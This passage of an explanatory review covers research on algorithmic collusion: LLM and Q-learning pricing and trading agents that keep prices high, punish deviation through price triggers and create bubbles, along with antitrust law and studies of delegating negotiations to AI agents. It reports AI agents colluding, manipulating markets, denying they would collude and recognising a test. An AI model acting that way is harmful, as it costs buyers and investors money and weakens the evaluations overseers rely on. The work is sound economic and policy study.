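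An apparent preference for collusion could also be ordinary business sense. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills preferred to undercut and overestimated how much undercutting would earn them.

Advice from a language model does not necessarily lead people to charge more. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), some human sellers could consult a chatbot. When the chatbot was the only help available, average prices were lower in pairs where both sellers used it. When sellers also received a nudge, average prices were higher in such pairs. Sellers chose whether to use the chatbot, so these differences may reflect the kind of people who used it.

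There is better evidence that language models coordinate more easily than people. People who want to fix prices have to find each other and agree on a figure, whereas Lee's Claude agents all started at 2.50 without communicating. This ease largely depends on the sellers using the same model, or models that happen to be compatible.

### What counts as an agreement

In antitrust cases, courts generally look for an agreement between competitors. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but a high price alone doesn't violate it. If two shops' agents email each other and settle on a minimum price, the emails are at least a written record of something like an agreement, though no person made it. An agreement is harder to find if each shop independently tells a language model to maximise long-run profit and both prices end up high.

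The first cases have been about competitors that share a supplier of pricing software. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, recount that in March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department told a court that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law. The Justice Department also sued RealPage, alleging that its software let landlords share sensitive data and align their rents. But in August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

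A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Two shops that happen to use the same language model could still argue that they never conspired.

Supporters of stricter rules argue that buyers pay the higher price whether or not anyone agreed to it. A requirement to prove intent could also reward firms for not knowing what their software does. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* lists possible remedies, including strict liability, which would make firms responsible for the outcome without proof of intent. Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose their prompts and test different wordings before using them.

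Jain and Kiran ran a small experiment in which two Gemini agents each decided how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent had specialised in one product after two rounds, but with a prompt about dominating the competition, they had only partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran report only one ten-round run for each prompt, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

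The main objection is that stricter rules could punish firms that did nothing wrong. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 answers no when asked whether it will collude, so a shopkeeper who asked would be reassured, and couldn't foresee how a phrase in the prompt would change its behaviour. High prices don't prove collusion either, since Lee's GPT agents set prices so high that they reduced their own profits. A law that penalised whichever seller raised the price would often penalise one that profited less than its competitors. Disclosing prompts may also reveal too little, because Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend on what history the agent sees and how it submits its prices, as well as on the prompt.

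Some remedies do not depend on intent. Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal access to data supports restricting data sharing, as in the RealPage case. Garra tested three other measures with the DeepSeek agents. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that charged random prices pushed them below it.

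## Collusion and price manipulation by informed traders in securities markets

Traders in a securities market can collude by limiting how much they buy or sell, even though they don't post prices for customers as shops do. An informed trader knows something about an asset's value that the price doesn't yet reflect. If the asset is underpriced, each purchase moves the price towards that value and reduces the profit on the other shares, so informed traders gain if they all trade less. Research on whether algorithms learn to do this has used only computer simulations, without human subjects.

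### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Suppose Greta and Hugo have each worked out that a share trading at $100 is worth $112, and everyone else will learn this tonight. Each places one order without seeing the other's. The price then rises by one cent for every share ordered, and both pay the new price. If Greta were the only one who knew, she would do best to buy 600 shares. The price would rise to $106, and she would earn $6 on each share, or $3,600 in total. If she bought 1,200, the price would reach $112 and she would earn nothing.

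Let v be the true value minus the current price, and let k be the price impact, the amount the price rises per share bought. Here v is $12 and k is $0.01. If Greta buys g shares and Hugo buys h, she earns g × (v − k(g + h)). Her best order is (v − kh)/(2k), so she should buy less the more Hugo buys.

- If they compete, each chooses the best order given the other's. Each buys v/(3k) shares and earns v²/(9k).
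- If they collude, they split the order that a single trader would place. Each buys v/(4k) shares and earns v²/(8k).

| Greta buys | Hugo buys | Price | Greta earns | Hugo earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Collusion raises each trader's profit by an eighth. The price moves by $6 instead of $8, so it reveals half of what the traders know instead of two thirds.

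The last row shows why they need a threat to keep holding back. If Hugo holds back, Greta can earn another $225 by buying 450 shares. If similar news arrives every round and Hugo responds to cheating with one round of competition, Greta loses only $200 in the next round, which is too little to deter her. Two rounds of competition would be enough if she values next round's profit at least about 67% as much as this round's.

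Punishment is harder here than in the pricing games, where sellers could see each other's prices. Hugo sees only the share price. If it ends up at $107.50, he can't tell whether Greta bought 450 shares or kept to 300 while strangers bought 150.

### The simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning algorithms can solve this problem. They extended a standard model of informed trading that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each round has a new asset, comparable to an option about to expire, and its value becomes known at the end of the round. The market has four kinds of participant:

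- Two speculators know the asset's value in advance.
- Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the value, such as a need for cash, so their orders are random.
- Some investors ignore news. They sell when the price is above its usual level and buy when it is below. Dou and colleagues have in mind small investors who follow chart patterns and pension funds that hedge their risks.
- A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, which it can't tell apart. Its pricing rule weighs the cost of holding inventory against the cost of pricing the asset wrongly.

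Only the speculators use Q-learning. Each has a table of 46,500 entries, with a row for every combination of the last price, the last value and the current value, and a column for each of 15 order sizes. The speculators never see each other's orders and are never told that they have a competitor.

In the main version, the investors who ignore news sell 500 units each time the price rises by 1. This keeps the price impact almost exactly at 1/500 whatever the speculators do, so the formulas for Greta and Hugo apply. With few such investors, the market maker would mainly try to infer the asset's value from the orders, and the price impact would depend on how the speculators traded.

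Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and stopped each one only when the speculators' strategies had not changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during US trading hours, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years, so firms would have to train the algorithm in a simulation first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that current trading algorithms may not rely exclusively on Q-learning.

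### How much the speculators gained

When there was little noise trading, the speculators reached about 75% on the profit measure used by Calvano and colleagues, where 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel.

Two traders who collude perfectly earn only an eighth more than two who compete, and the speculators' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Greta and Hugo would get 75% of the extra profit from perfect collusion by buying 350 shares each, halfway between what they would buy if they competed and if they colluded. The price would rise to $107 and each would earn $1,750.

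More collusion also made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. The model's formulas give a rough idea of the size of these effects if the speculators hold back as much as Greta and Hugo do at 350 shares:

- Mispricing, the gap between the price and the true value, is 25% wider than under competition ($5 instead of $4 in the example).
- Informativeness, which compares the variance of the speculators' total orders with that of the noise traders' orders, is 23% lower.
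- Liquidity is about 30% lower. Dou and colleagues measure it by how little the market maker's holdings change when noise traders buy or sell.

The fall in liquidity matters less than it would appear from the percentage, because the market maker's holdings are close to zero in this market anyway and other traders move the price by 1/500 per unit whether or not the speculators collude. The loss of price accuracy is more serious, since people outside the market may also rely on the price.

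The next table gives the average gain or loss per round at three levels of noise. The market maker roughly broke even in each.

| Noise trading (standard deviation of orders) | Each speculator | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Noise traders lose money because their own orders move the price against them. At 1/500 per unit, this costs them an average of 20 or 125 a round however the speculators behave. The extra profit from collusion must therefore come from the investors who ignore news, even in the last row, where those investors would have gained more if the speculators had competed. These figures don't support Dou and colleagues' conclusion that collusion in noisy markets comes partly at the noise traders' expense.

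However, most of the speculators' profit did not come from collusion. The formulas imply that each would have earned about 49 a round if they had competed. About 98 of the 108 that the other investors lost in the quietest market was therefore the ordinary cost of trading with someone better informed.

The possible gain from collusion is larger when more traders share the information. With the price impact fixed, nine colluding traders would earn 2.8 times as much as nine competing ones. In the simulations with little noise, speculators captured a smaller share of the possible gain once there were four or more of them. But a small share of a large gain could still hurt other investors more than 75% of the smaller gain possible with two speculators.

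### Punishment triggered by the price

When noise is low, the speculators use the price to monitor each other. They hold back as long as the price moves about as much as it would if everyone were holding back. If it moves too far, they suspect cheating and compete for a while before holding back again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and Edward Green and Robert Porter described it in 1984.

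Dou and colleagues checked for this in trained speculators by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders, which pushed the price too far. When the order was only 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the speculators did not react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount in all three cases. The reaction was much weaker a round later and then faded. This matches the theory, which predicts that the response depends on whether the price crosses a threshold rather than on how far it crosses.

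In another test, the researchers forced one speculator to place a larger order for a single round. That speculator earned more in that round, and the other earned less. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The result closely resembles the price wars that Calvano and colleagues provoked with forced price cuts.

The strongest evidence that the threat of punishment sustains collusion comes from removing the last price from the speculators' tables. Without it, they could not respond to signs of cheating, and the profit measure fell to zero. Collusion also weakened when the speculators put less weight on future profits, which would make later punishment less of a deterrent.

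The algorithms arrive at this strategy without reasoning about a competitor. Dou and colleagues explain the process roughly as follows:

1. At first, both speculators choose orders at random. Large orders earn more against a random trader, so both tables rate them highly in every situation.
2. As random choices become rarer, both speculators place large orders. The price moves a long way and profits fall to the competitive level, so the ratings of large orders after a large price move fall too.
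3. Now and then both place small orders, and the price moves only a little. A large order in the next round leads back to the situation with low profits, so the rating of large orders after a small price move also falls. Eventually it drops below the rating of small orders, which has hardly changed since the random phase.
4. Both speculators now place small orders after a small price move. This produces another small price move and higher profits, which raise the rating of small orders further.

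After a large price move, large orders still have the highest rating, so the speculators still place them. This punishes a cheater just as a deliberate deterrent would, although the speculators don't intend to deter anyone.

Collusion through price triggers works only if speculators can tell from the price how others have been trading. Heavy noise trading hides their orders, so a small and a large order lead to much the same range of prices. Price triggers also fail when few investors ignore news, even if noise is low. In that case the market maker tries to infer the asset's value from the orders, and speculators have to keep their orders small relative to the noise to avoid revealing it. The price then mostly reflects noise, so cheating is hard to detect.

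### A learning bias that looks like collusion

Speculators also earned more than the competitive profit when noise was high, but for a different reason. Suppose that Greta and Hugo are algorithms, that Hugo buys 300 shares, and that noise traders either buy or sell 1,000 shares with equal probability. Greta's profit is now:

| Greta buys | If noise traders buy | If noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
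| 300 | −$1,200 | +$4,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | −$2,475 | +$6,525 | $2,025 |

The larger order is better on average but more exposed to bad luck. After several large losses in a row, its rating in Greta's table falls below that of the smaller order, so she stops choosing it and its rating stays too low. A run of good luck has no such lasting effect, because she keeps placing the larger order and its rating returns to the true average. Large orders therefore fall out of use over time. Random experiments could correct the low rating, but they become rarer and their results are just as noisy.

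Both speculators end up trading cautiously, and each benefits from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and call the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence". When they forced one speculator to place a larger order in a noisy market, it earned more at the other's expense, and neither reacted in the next round. The weight the speculators placed on future profits also had little effect. At medium levels of noise, neither mechanism works as well, and the profit measure is lower.

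By the strict definition used earlier for sellers, the behaviour in noisy markets is a failure to learn rather than collusion. Dou and colleagues concede that it may not be collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term, but argue that it matters just as much because it affects profits and prices in largely the same way.

The difference affects how long the extra profits would last. The bias depends on the learning rate. When both speculators used the standard rate of 0.01, the profit measure in the noisy market was about 70%. When both used 0.001, which gives a few unlucky rounds less weight, it was about 20%. When only one used the lower rate, that speculator's measure rose to about 80% and the other's fell to about 20%. A firm would therefore gain by switching to the lower rate, but most of the extra profit would disappear once its competitor switched too.

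Dou and colleagues reply that speculators may avoid this race. In a further simulation, the algorithms also learned which learning rate to use and often settled on high rates, which kept both crude and profitable. But people choose a trading firm's algorithms, and firms spend heavily to outperform one another. Cautious trading therefore seems less likely to last when it comes from a shared mistake than when it comes from the threat of punishment, where a large order is followed by lower profits.

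### Creating a bubble together

The speculators in these simulations collude by trading too little. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by Dou and the same co-authors, describes speculators that learn to trade too much. They buy together until the price is well above the asset's value, then sell together to the investors who have followed them. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and then buying.

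Suppose that good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $112. Greta and Hugo buy until the price reaches $112 and then keep buying. Other investors see the price rising and buy too, which takes it to $120, $8 more than the share is worth. Greta and Hugo sell to them as the price falls sharply back to $112.

This is harder to coordinate than holding back, for two reasons. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would prefer to sell before the others do, so a plan to wait may collapse just before it becomes profitable. If someone spoils the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish them. The speculators in Dou's simulations overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more complicated set of price triggers.

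The result depends on several assumptions:

- Some investors buy because the price has risen, and there are enough of them to move it. The speculators learned to create bubbles when this kind of trading was strong.
- Arbitrageurs, who would normally sell an overpriced asset until its price fell, face limits on how much they can trade.
- Only a few speculators have the information.
- The speculators' algorithms can plan. The ordinary Q-learning speculators only react to what has happened, whereas these have a module that anticipates how today's trades will affect later opportunities.

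The first assumption is plausible. People in the forecasting experiments also followed trends when feedback was positive, but none of them faced a group of traders trying to exploit this habit. After losing money in a few crashes, real investors might stop following trends or try to sell first. The second assumption is more likely to hold for shares that are expensive or impossible to sell short than for those of a large, heavily traded company.

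If the assumptions do hold, speculators who create bubbles make the price more volatile, whereas those who hold back keep it too close to its old level. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper published by the European Central Bank, Goldstein suggests that regulators responsible for stability may therefore have more reason to worry about planning algorithms than about simple collusion.

### Would people do the same?

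Goldstein, who co-wrote both simulation studies, argues that research on human traders may be a poor guide to markets of algorithms. Q-learning stores the result of each action in each situation, and Goldstein thinks this may lead to collusion more naturally than the way people form expectations. Regulators generally assume that people find it hard to keep colluding without talking to each other, so they look for messages or other evidence of intent, which algorithms may not leave when they collude.

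The evidence from pricing games supports only part of this. People in Werner's market also kept prices high without communicating, though less successfully than pairs of algorithms that had trained together, so people and algorithms differ in degree. People have probably colluded in financial markets too. Dou and colleagues cite several studies that found evidence of it, the earliest by William Christie and Paul Schultz in 1994.

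Algorithms could still have a greater advantage over people in securities trading than in price-setting. A human trader would have to notice that the price had moved slightly too far, decide whether noise or cheating was to blame, and expect others to reach the same conclusion. In the simulated market with little noise, an extra order of 2.5% of a speculator's usual size was enough to trigger punishment. People might miss such a small signal, or they might collude more crudely and still do well. It wouldn't be difficult to test this by putting two people in the speculators' place and tying their earnings to their trading profits.

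Goldstein also sees simulations as more reliable than laboratory experiments in one respect, because people may not behave in a laboratory as they do at work, while an algorithm has no way to detect which setting it is in. This is true of a Q-learning table but less true of language models, which sometimes recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the vending simulation. Even a Q-learning speculator could behave differently in a real market, because the noise traders, other investors and market maker it learned from all followed the researchers' formulas.

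People and algorithms will probably share markets for some time. Goldstein is working on a model in which algorithms learn better from prices and other market data, while people have sources of information that algorithms lack. Goldstein (2026) reports in slides on the same subject that early theoretical results suggest people may keep an advantage in many cases. The model could also change the conclusions about collusion. If a well-informed person trades aggressively whenever two algorithms hold back, the price will move further and the algorithms will have less to gain from doing so.

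### Is it collusion without an agreement?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues state in their abstract that the speculators had no agreement, communication or intent. Brown sees the behaviour as part of how markets normally work.

This is partly true, because informed traders hold back even when they compete, to avoid paying more than necessary. Greta and Hugo are not colluding when they stop at 400 shares each, even though this leaves a third of their information out of the price. The simulated speculators also made most of their profits from being better informed.

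Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour rather than intent. Traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by trading more. Greta and Hugo meet this definition when they trade 300 shares each, but not when they trade 400.

The test without past prices is the best answer to Brown in the case of the price trigger. When the speculators could no longer see the last price, they traded more aggressively and their extra profit vanished. They would have had no reason to change their trading if they had been showing only the normal caution of informed traders. Their restraint must therefore have depended on how they expected the market to respond, as it does in a cartel.

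Brown's objection is much stronger for noisy markets, where the speculators don't respond to each other's orders at all. Each has wrongly concluded that large orders are a bad idea, and calling this collusion stretches the word to cover two traders who happen to be too cautious. The definition used by Dou and colleagues includes such cases because it requires neither punishment nor any response to the other trader's actions.

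### Manipulation and intent

The disagreement has legal consequences because antitrust law, which also applies to financial markets, generally requires an agreement, as the cases about pricing software showed. According to Dou and colleagues, securities law is the main law governing trading, but both the SEC and the US Department of Justice can act when manipulation also harms competition.

Whether a trade counts as manipulation usually depends on why it was made, because manipulative trades can look normal. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934, for example, prohibits a series of trades that raises a share's price for the purpose of inducing others to buy it. Two funds might both buy a share at $105 and sell it at $118. One thought the share was cheap and sold when it no longer was. The other bought to attract trend-followers and then sold to them. Only the second is a manipulator, and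 a regulator would normally need messages, testimony or a revealing pattern of orders to tell the two apart.

The speculators that create bubbles behave like the second fund, but their algorithms contain only a profit goal and estimates of what each action will earn, with no aim of misleading anyone. The firm that uses the algorithm might not intend to mislead anyone either, at least until it notices where the profits come from. If it then carries on, intent would presumably be easier to argue.

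Speculators that buy less than they profitably could are even further from the usual idea of manipulation. They place real orders at prices that reflect part of what they know, and traders have no general duty to buy more. Unless the speculators had an agreement, it is hard to say which rule they would have broken.

Goldstein suggests that regulators may need a different approach to algorithmic trading, since they can't rely on evidence of communication or intent. They could judge trading by its effects, but the effects of collusion are hard to see from outside. Dou and colleagues had set the asset's value themselves and could calculate the competitive order, so they could measure how much the speculators held back. A regulator who sees a fund buy 350 shares doesn't know whether 400 would have been the competitive number. A rule against trading too cautiously would also catch traders who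 were unsure of their information or wanted to avoid risk.

Regulators could instead examine the algorithms. If they had copies of the programs that trade a particular asset, they could force one to place a large order and watch whether the others respond, as the simulations did. This would expose a price trigger without requiring evidence of intent. It would not detect the learning bias, which involves no response. Competing firms would also have to hand over some of their most valuable secrets.

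## Delegating economic decisions to an AI agent

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided who would use an algorithm. Outside the laboratory, people and firms decide for themselves whether to use one, and they usually keep some control over what the agent does.

The person keeps the most control when the agent only gives advice. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which studies negotiations between several parties, distinguishes advisors and coaches from delegates, which act for the person. If the person has a right to override the agent, its decision stands unless the person changes it. Without that right, the person may still choose the agent or write its instructions before it starts. In the most extreme form of delegation, the person decides nothing, like the participants in Werner's pricing experiment who only received an algorithm's profits.

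### Giving up control on purpose

The obvious cost of giving up control is that the person can't correct the agent's mistakes. But it can also be an advantage.

Suppose Ruth wants to sell her car to Amir. A dealer would pay her $18,000 for it and charge him $22,000 for a similar one, so a sale between them creates a surplus of $4,000. If Ruth asks for $21,500 in person, Amir can hold out for less, because he knows she would rather take $20,000 than lose the sale. But suppose an agent negotiates for her, with orders not to go below $21,500 and no way to contact her. Holding out is now pointless, so Amir does best to pay $21,500, which is $500 less than the dealer would charge.

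Economists call this commitment, and Thomas Schelling described its use in bargaining in a 1956 essay. It works only if Amir knows about the orders and believes that Ruth can't change them. It backfires if Amir has told his own agent to pay no more than $18,500, because then there is no sale and the $4,000 is lost.

A rule that others know can also be exploited. If Amir learns that Ruth's agent accepts anything above $18,000, he will offer $18,001. A safe rule leaves the other side no better option than to cooperate. The win-stay, lose-shift rule that Werner's pricing algorithm learned is safe in a market with two sellers, because undercutting the algorithm there is unprofitable.

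### Offering sellers a collusive algorithm

Normann and colleagues gave people the choice of using that algorithm. Their 300 participants played in pairs in the market with 60 buyers, where 4 is the monopoly price and 1 the competitive price. There were three versions, with 100 participants each:

- **No algorithm:** people set their own prices.
- **Recommendations:** at the start of each game, a seller could choose to have the algorithm suggest a price every round. The seller could override any suggestion.
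- **Full delegation:** at the start of each game, a seller could hand over all pricing decisions until the game ended.

Everyone first practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds, then played five games with new pairings each time. Those who could use the algorithm also saw average profits from Werner's experiment. Sellers there earned an average of 2,120 each if both used the algorithm and 1,313 each if neither did. If only one used it, that seller earned 1,190 on average and the other 1,577.

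These figures gave sellers a reason to hesitate, since using the algorithm was worse than not using it if the other seller didn't use it. But using it was still the better choice for any seller who thought the other was at least 19% likely to use it too.

Between 45% and 86% of sellers used the algorithm, depending on the version and the game. The share fell from 86% in the first game to 77% in the last in the version with recommendations, and from 70% to 47% in the version with full delegation. People were therefore more willing to use the algorithm when they could override it, as earlier experiments on forecasting had also found.

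The table shows the average market price:

| Version | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |

Full delegation raised prices at first, but by the last game both groups with access to a collusive algorithm had lower prices than the group without one. This change happened mostly because people in the group without an algorithm learned to keep prices high by themselves.

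The evidence is strong for recommendations (p = 0.002 in the last game) but weaker for full delegation. With full delegation, the difference in the last game is significant in a regression, but not in a simpler test that compares the ten groups in each version (p = 0.11). Over all five games, full delegation had no clear effect on the average price.

### Undercutting and overriding

When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4. But after the first game this happened in only about a quarter of the markets, and in about half, only one seller delegated. The table shows a seller's average profit per round with full delegation:

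| | Other seller delegates | Other seller sets own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delegates | 120 | 57 |
| Seller sets own prices | 95 | 50 |

On average, then, sellers earned more by delegating, whatever the other seller did, but earnings varied widely. A person facing the algorithm could earn 120 a round by always charging 4, but only 27% did so. In 35% of these markets, the person alternated between 3 and 1, the same trick as in Werner's experiment. This earns the person an average of 105 and leaves the seller who delegated with 15. In practice, sellers who delegated earned 21 a round against this trick and 90 otherwise, so those who had met it had reason to stop delegating.

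The algorithm's commitment thus works on a competitor who wants to maximise profit, but not on one who will give up 15 a round to leave the other seller far behind. Normann and colleagues believe that many people wanted to get ahead in this way, since these people had practised against the algorithm and seen how profitable cooperation was. But they also cite an experiment by Duffy and others in which people betrayed a cooperative robot too often, even though no other person lost money by it. Some of the undercutting is therefore probably a mistake, made because the immediate gain is easier to notice than the larger loss that follows.

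Prices were also low when neither seller delegated. In the first game, they averaged about 1.6, compared with 2.5 when no algorithm was available, although the sellers faced the same task in both cases. People who refuse a collusive algorithm may be more competitive to begin with. Some opened with a low price to find out whether the other seller was using the algorithm, which spoiled the chance of cooperation if the other seller was a person.

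With recommendations, both sellers used the algorithm in 62 to 72% of markets, but the price in these markets averaged only about 2.5 because sellers could override the algorithm. When it recommended a price of 4, sellers followed it 50 to 79% of the time, depending on the game, and those who deviated often undercut. The algorithm then punished the deviation by recommending a price of 1 to both sellers. It would recommend 4 again only after both had charged 1 in the same round, but sellers charged more than 1 in 32 to 43% of cases. They may have been trying to restore the high price, but they prolonged the punishment, which lasted 1.9 rounds on average instead of one, and 3.1 when only one seller was receiving recommendations. When the algorithm recommended returning to 4, only 37% complied.

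The right to override also made the algorithm harder to recognise. After each game, participants estimated the chance that the other seller had used it. With full delegation, the average estimate was 81% when the other seller had used it and 38% when they hadn't. With recommendations, the averages were 59% and 46%. A commitment can influence people only if they know about it, and a seller who can override every price hasn't made one.

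Recommendations didn't raise average prices in a market with three sellers either. In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, Hunold and Werner (2025) gave all three sellers the same suggested price each round, on a scale from 1 to 10. One algorithm suggested 10, but if anyone deviated, it suggested 1 for three rounds. It didn't change the average price, but it widened the range of outcomes, and some markets became more collusive. A milder algorithm, which responded to undercutting by suggesting the lowest price of the previous round, lowered prices. If one seller charged 9, it suggested 9 to everyone, and someone might then charge 8.

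Collusive software could still do harm. In a case about hotels, US enforcers have argued that even non-binding recommendations can help firms collude, and the more collusive markets in Hunold and Werner's experiment are consistent with that. Normann and colleagues' result depends on about half of the sellers refusing to delegate. They mention a large online retailer where the algorithm sets prices by default and staff step in only to change them. If all competitors worked like that and staff rarely stepped in, the better guide would be the quarter of markets in which both sellers delegated, where the price was 4.

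### Trading robots under human control

In an asset market, commitment might help in a different way, by stopping traders from getting carried away in a bubble. Asparouhova and colleagues tested this by varying how much control people kept over their trading robots. Everyone could also trade by hand. In one version they could halt and replace a robot whenever they liked, in another they couldn't halt it, and in a third they had to use a robot.

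Bubbles were no smaller with robots than with manual trading alone, and the robots made the early rounds worse. The researchers had expected robots to reduce mispricing, especially when people were more tightly bound to them. The gap between bids and asks was also wider with robots, which makes trading more expensive. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, a summary of the experiment, reports sudden crashes and price surges that didn't occur under manual trading.

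One possible reason is that a robot can carry out a bad plan as reliably as a good one. If its owner plans to buy in a rising market and sell later, having to follow the robot doesn't correct the plan. Robots should do better when the owner knows what the good is worth. In Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues' *For Better or For Worse* (2022), each trader had a private value for the good, and robots based their orders on that value and a margin the trader chose. Results from six sessions supported many predictions of economic theory.

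### Negotiating through written instructions

People control a language-model agent mainly by what they write to it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota Camry. The values were the same as for Ruth and Amir, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide and got nothing if they failed to agree.

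Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer agent and one for a seller agent. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus based on the surplus their agents obtained. For comparison, other people negotiated the same sale with each other in person, under the same incentives.

Price outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though everyone had the same goal and the agents shared a model. According to a summary by eLLMo, which sells simulated buyers and so has an interest in the result, the variance was 16.5% higher with agents, with about 300 people in each part of the study. That makes the typical distance from the average only 8% larger. This small increase is therefore less surprising than the fact that delegation didn't make outcomes more alike.

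Fairness is part of the explanation. When people negotiated in person, the most common outcome was an equal split of the surplus, at a price of $20,000. According to eLLMo, this happened in about 35% of their deals, compared with 14% for agents. An agent not instructed to be fair may settle anywhere in the range, and some sellers' agents ended up with almost nothing.

The instructions also probably differed more in their effects than the people who wrote them intended. Suppose Amir tells his agent to open at $18,000 and raise its offer in $50 steps, while Ruth tells hers to be pleasant and close the deal quickly. In person, Ruth might persuade Amir to offer more or lose patience with him, but her agent will make the same concession to every stubborn buyer.

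In notes on a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that 73% of the variation in outcomes could be traced to the people who wrote the agents' instructions. Differences in wording explained 63%, while measured characteristics such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17%. The gender gap in outcomes through agents was the reverse of the gap in person, although the agents weren't told their authors' gender.

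Each set of instructions could be tried against many others, so a consistently good set stood out. The people who negotiated in person were each paired with only one partner, so their skill can't be separated from their partner's. The 73% figure therefore doesn't show that individuals matter more when they delegate.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". They also describe a "specification hazard", which arises because instructions can't cover every situation and the agent may fill the gaps in a way that doesn't serve its owner. For example, a seller may mention a minor preference for a quick sale, and her agent may give up $2,000 to get one.

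Some of this fluency may be ordinary negotiating knowledge. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. After more than 180,000 negotiations, they concluded in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that principles from the theory of human negotiation remained crucial. Bronevetsky's notes suggest, however, that the wording of prompts may matter less if agents are specially trained to negotiate.

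### A market with real goods

According to Imas and colleagues, using a better model made little difference to the car negotiations. *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, suggests the opposite. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how the agent should negotiate. After the interview, nobody could intervene.

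The company ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The deals counted in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and people then exchanged the goods.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one case, the same buyer's agent bought the same broken bicycle for $65 from Opus and for $38 from Haiku. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

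A simple comparison of average prices is less clear. They were as follows in the two mixed markets, as listed by the blogger dgallitelli:

| Seller | Buyer | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Haiku buyers seem to have paid Opus sellers far too much, but Haiku sellers got slightly more from Opus buyers than Opus sellers did. This is probably because each row contains different goods. Estimates for the same item avoid this problem, although Anthropic notes that they may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

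When both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects on price nearly cancel out, and the price rises by $0.23. Each person gains from having the stronger model, but if everyone has it, prices barely change and everyone has paid more for their agent. *AI Mediators* (2026) treats the choice of an agent's design as a game that people play before the agents meet, and shows that its equilibria can be collectively harmful. An expensive model could still be worth it for everyone if it found trades that a cheap one missed. Project Deal doesn't show whether this happens, because it reports prices and numbers of deals but not the surplus.

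People didn't seem to notice when they had a weaker agent. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, this difference could be chance, but a real preference for Opus could also have gone undetected. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that people didn't notice, though they may have been judging whether $38 was a reasonable price for a broken bicycle, not whether another agent could have got $65.

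Unlike in the car study, instructions had little measurable effect. People who asked for aggressive negotiation didn't sell significantly more items or pay significantly less. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview.

The two studies may not contradict each other. In the car study, the agents knew exactly what they were bargaining over, and participants had written and tested a detailed strategy. In Project Deal, agents worked from short interviews and had more than 500 items to choose from, which left more decisions to the model. The measures also differed, since Anthropic tested only whether instructions were aggressive, while Imas and colleagues counted every difference in wording. An aggressive tone could be useless in both settings, while a good opening price or a plan for concessions could help.

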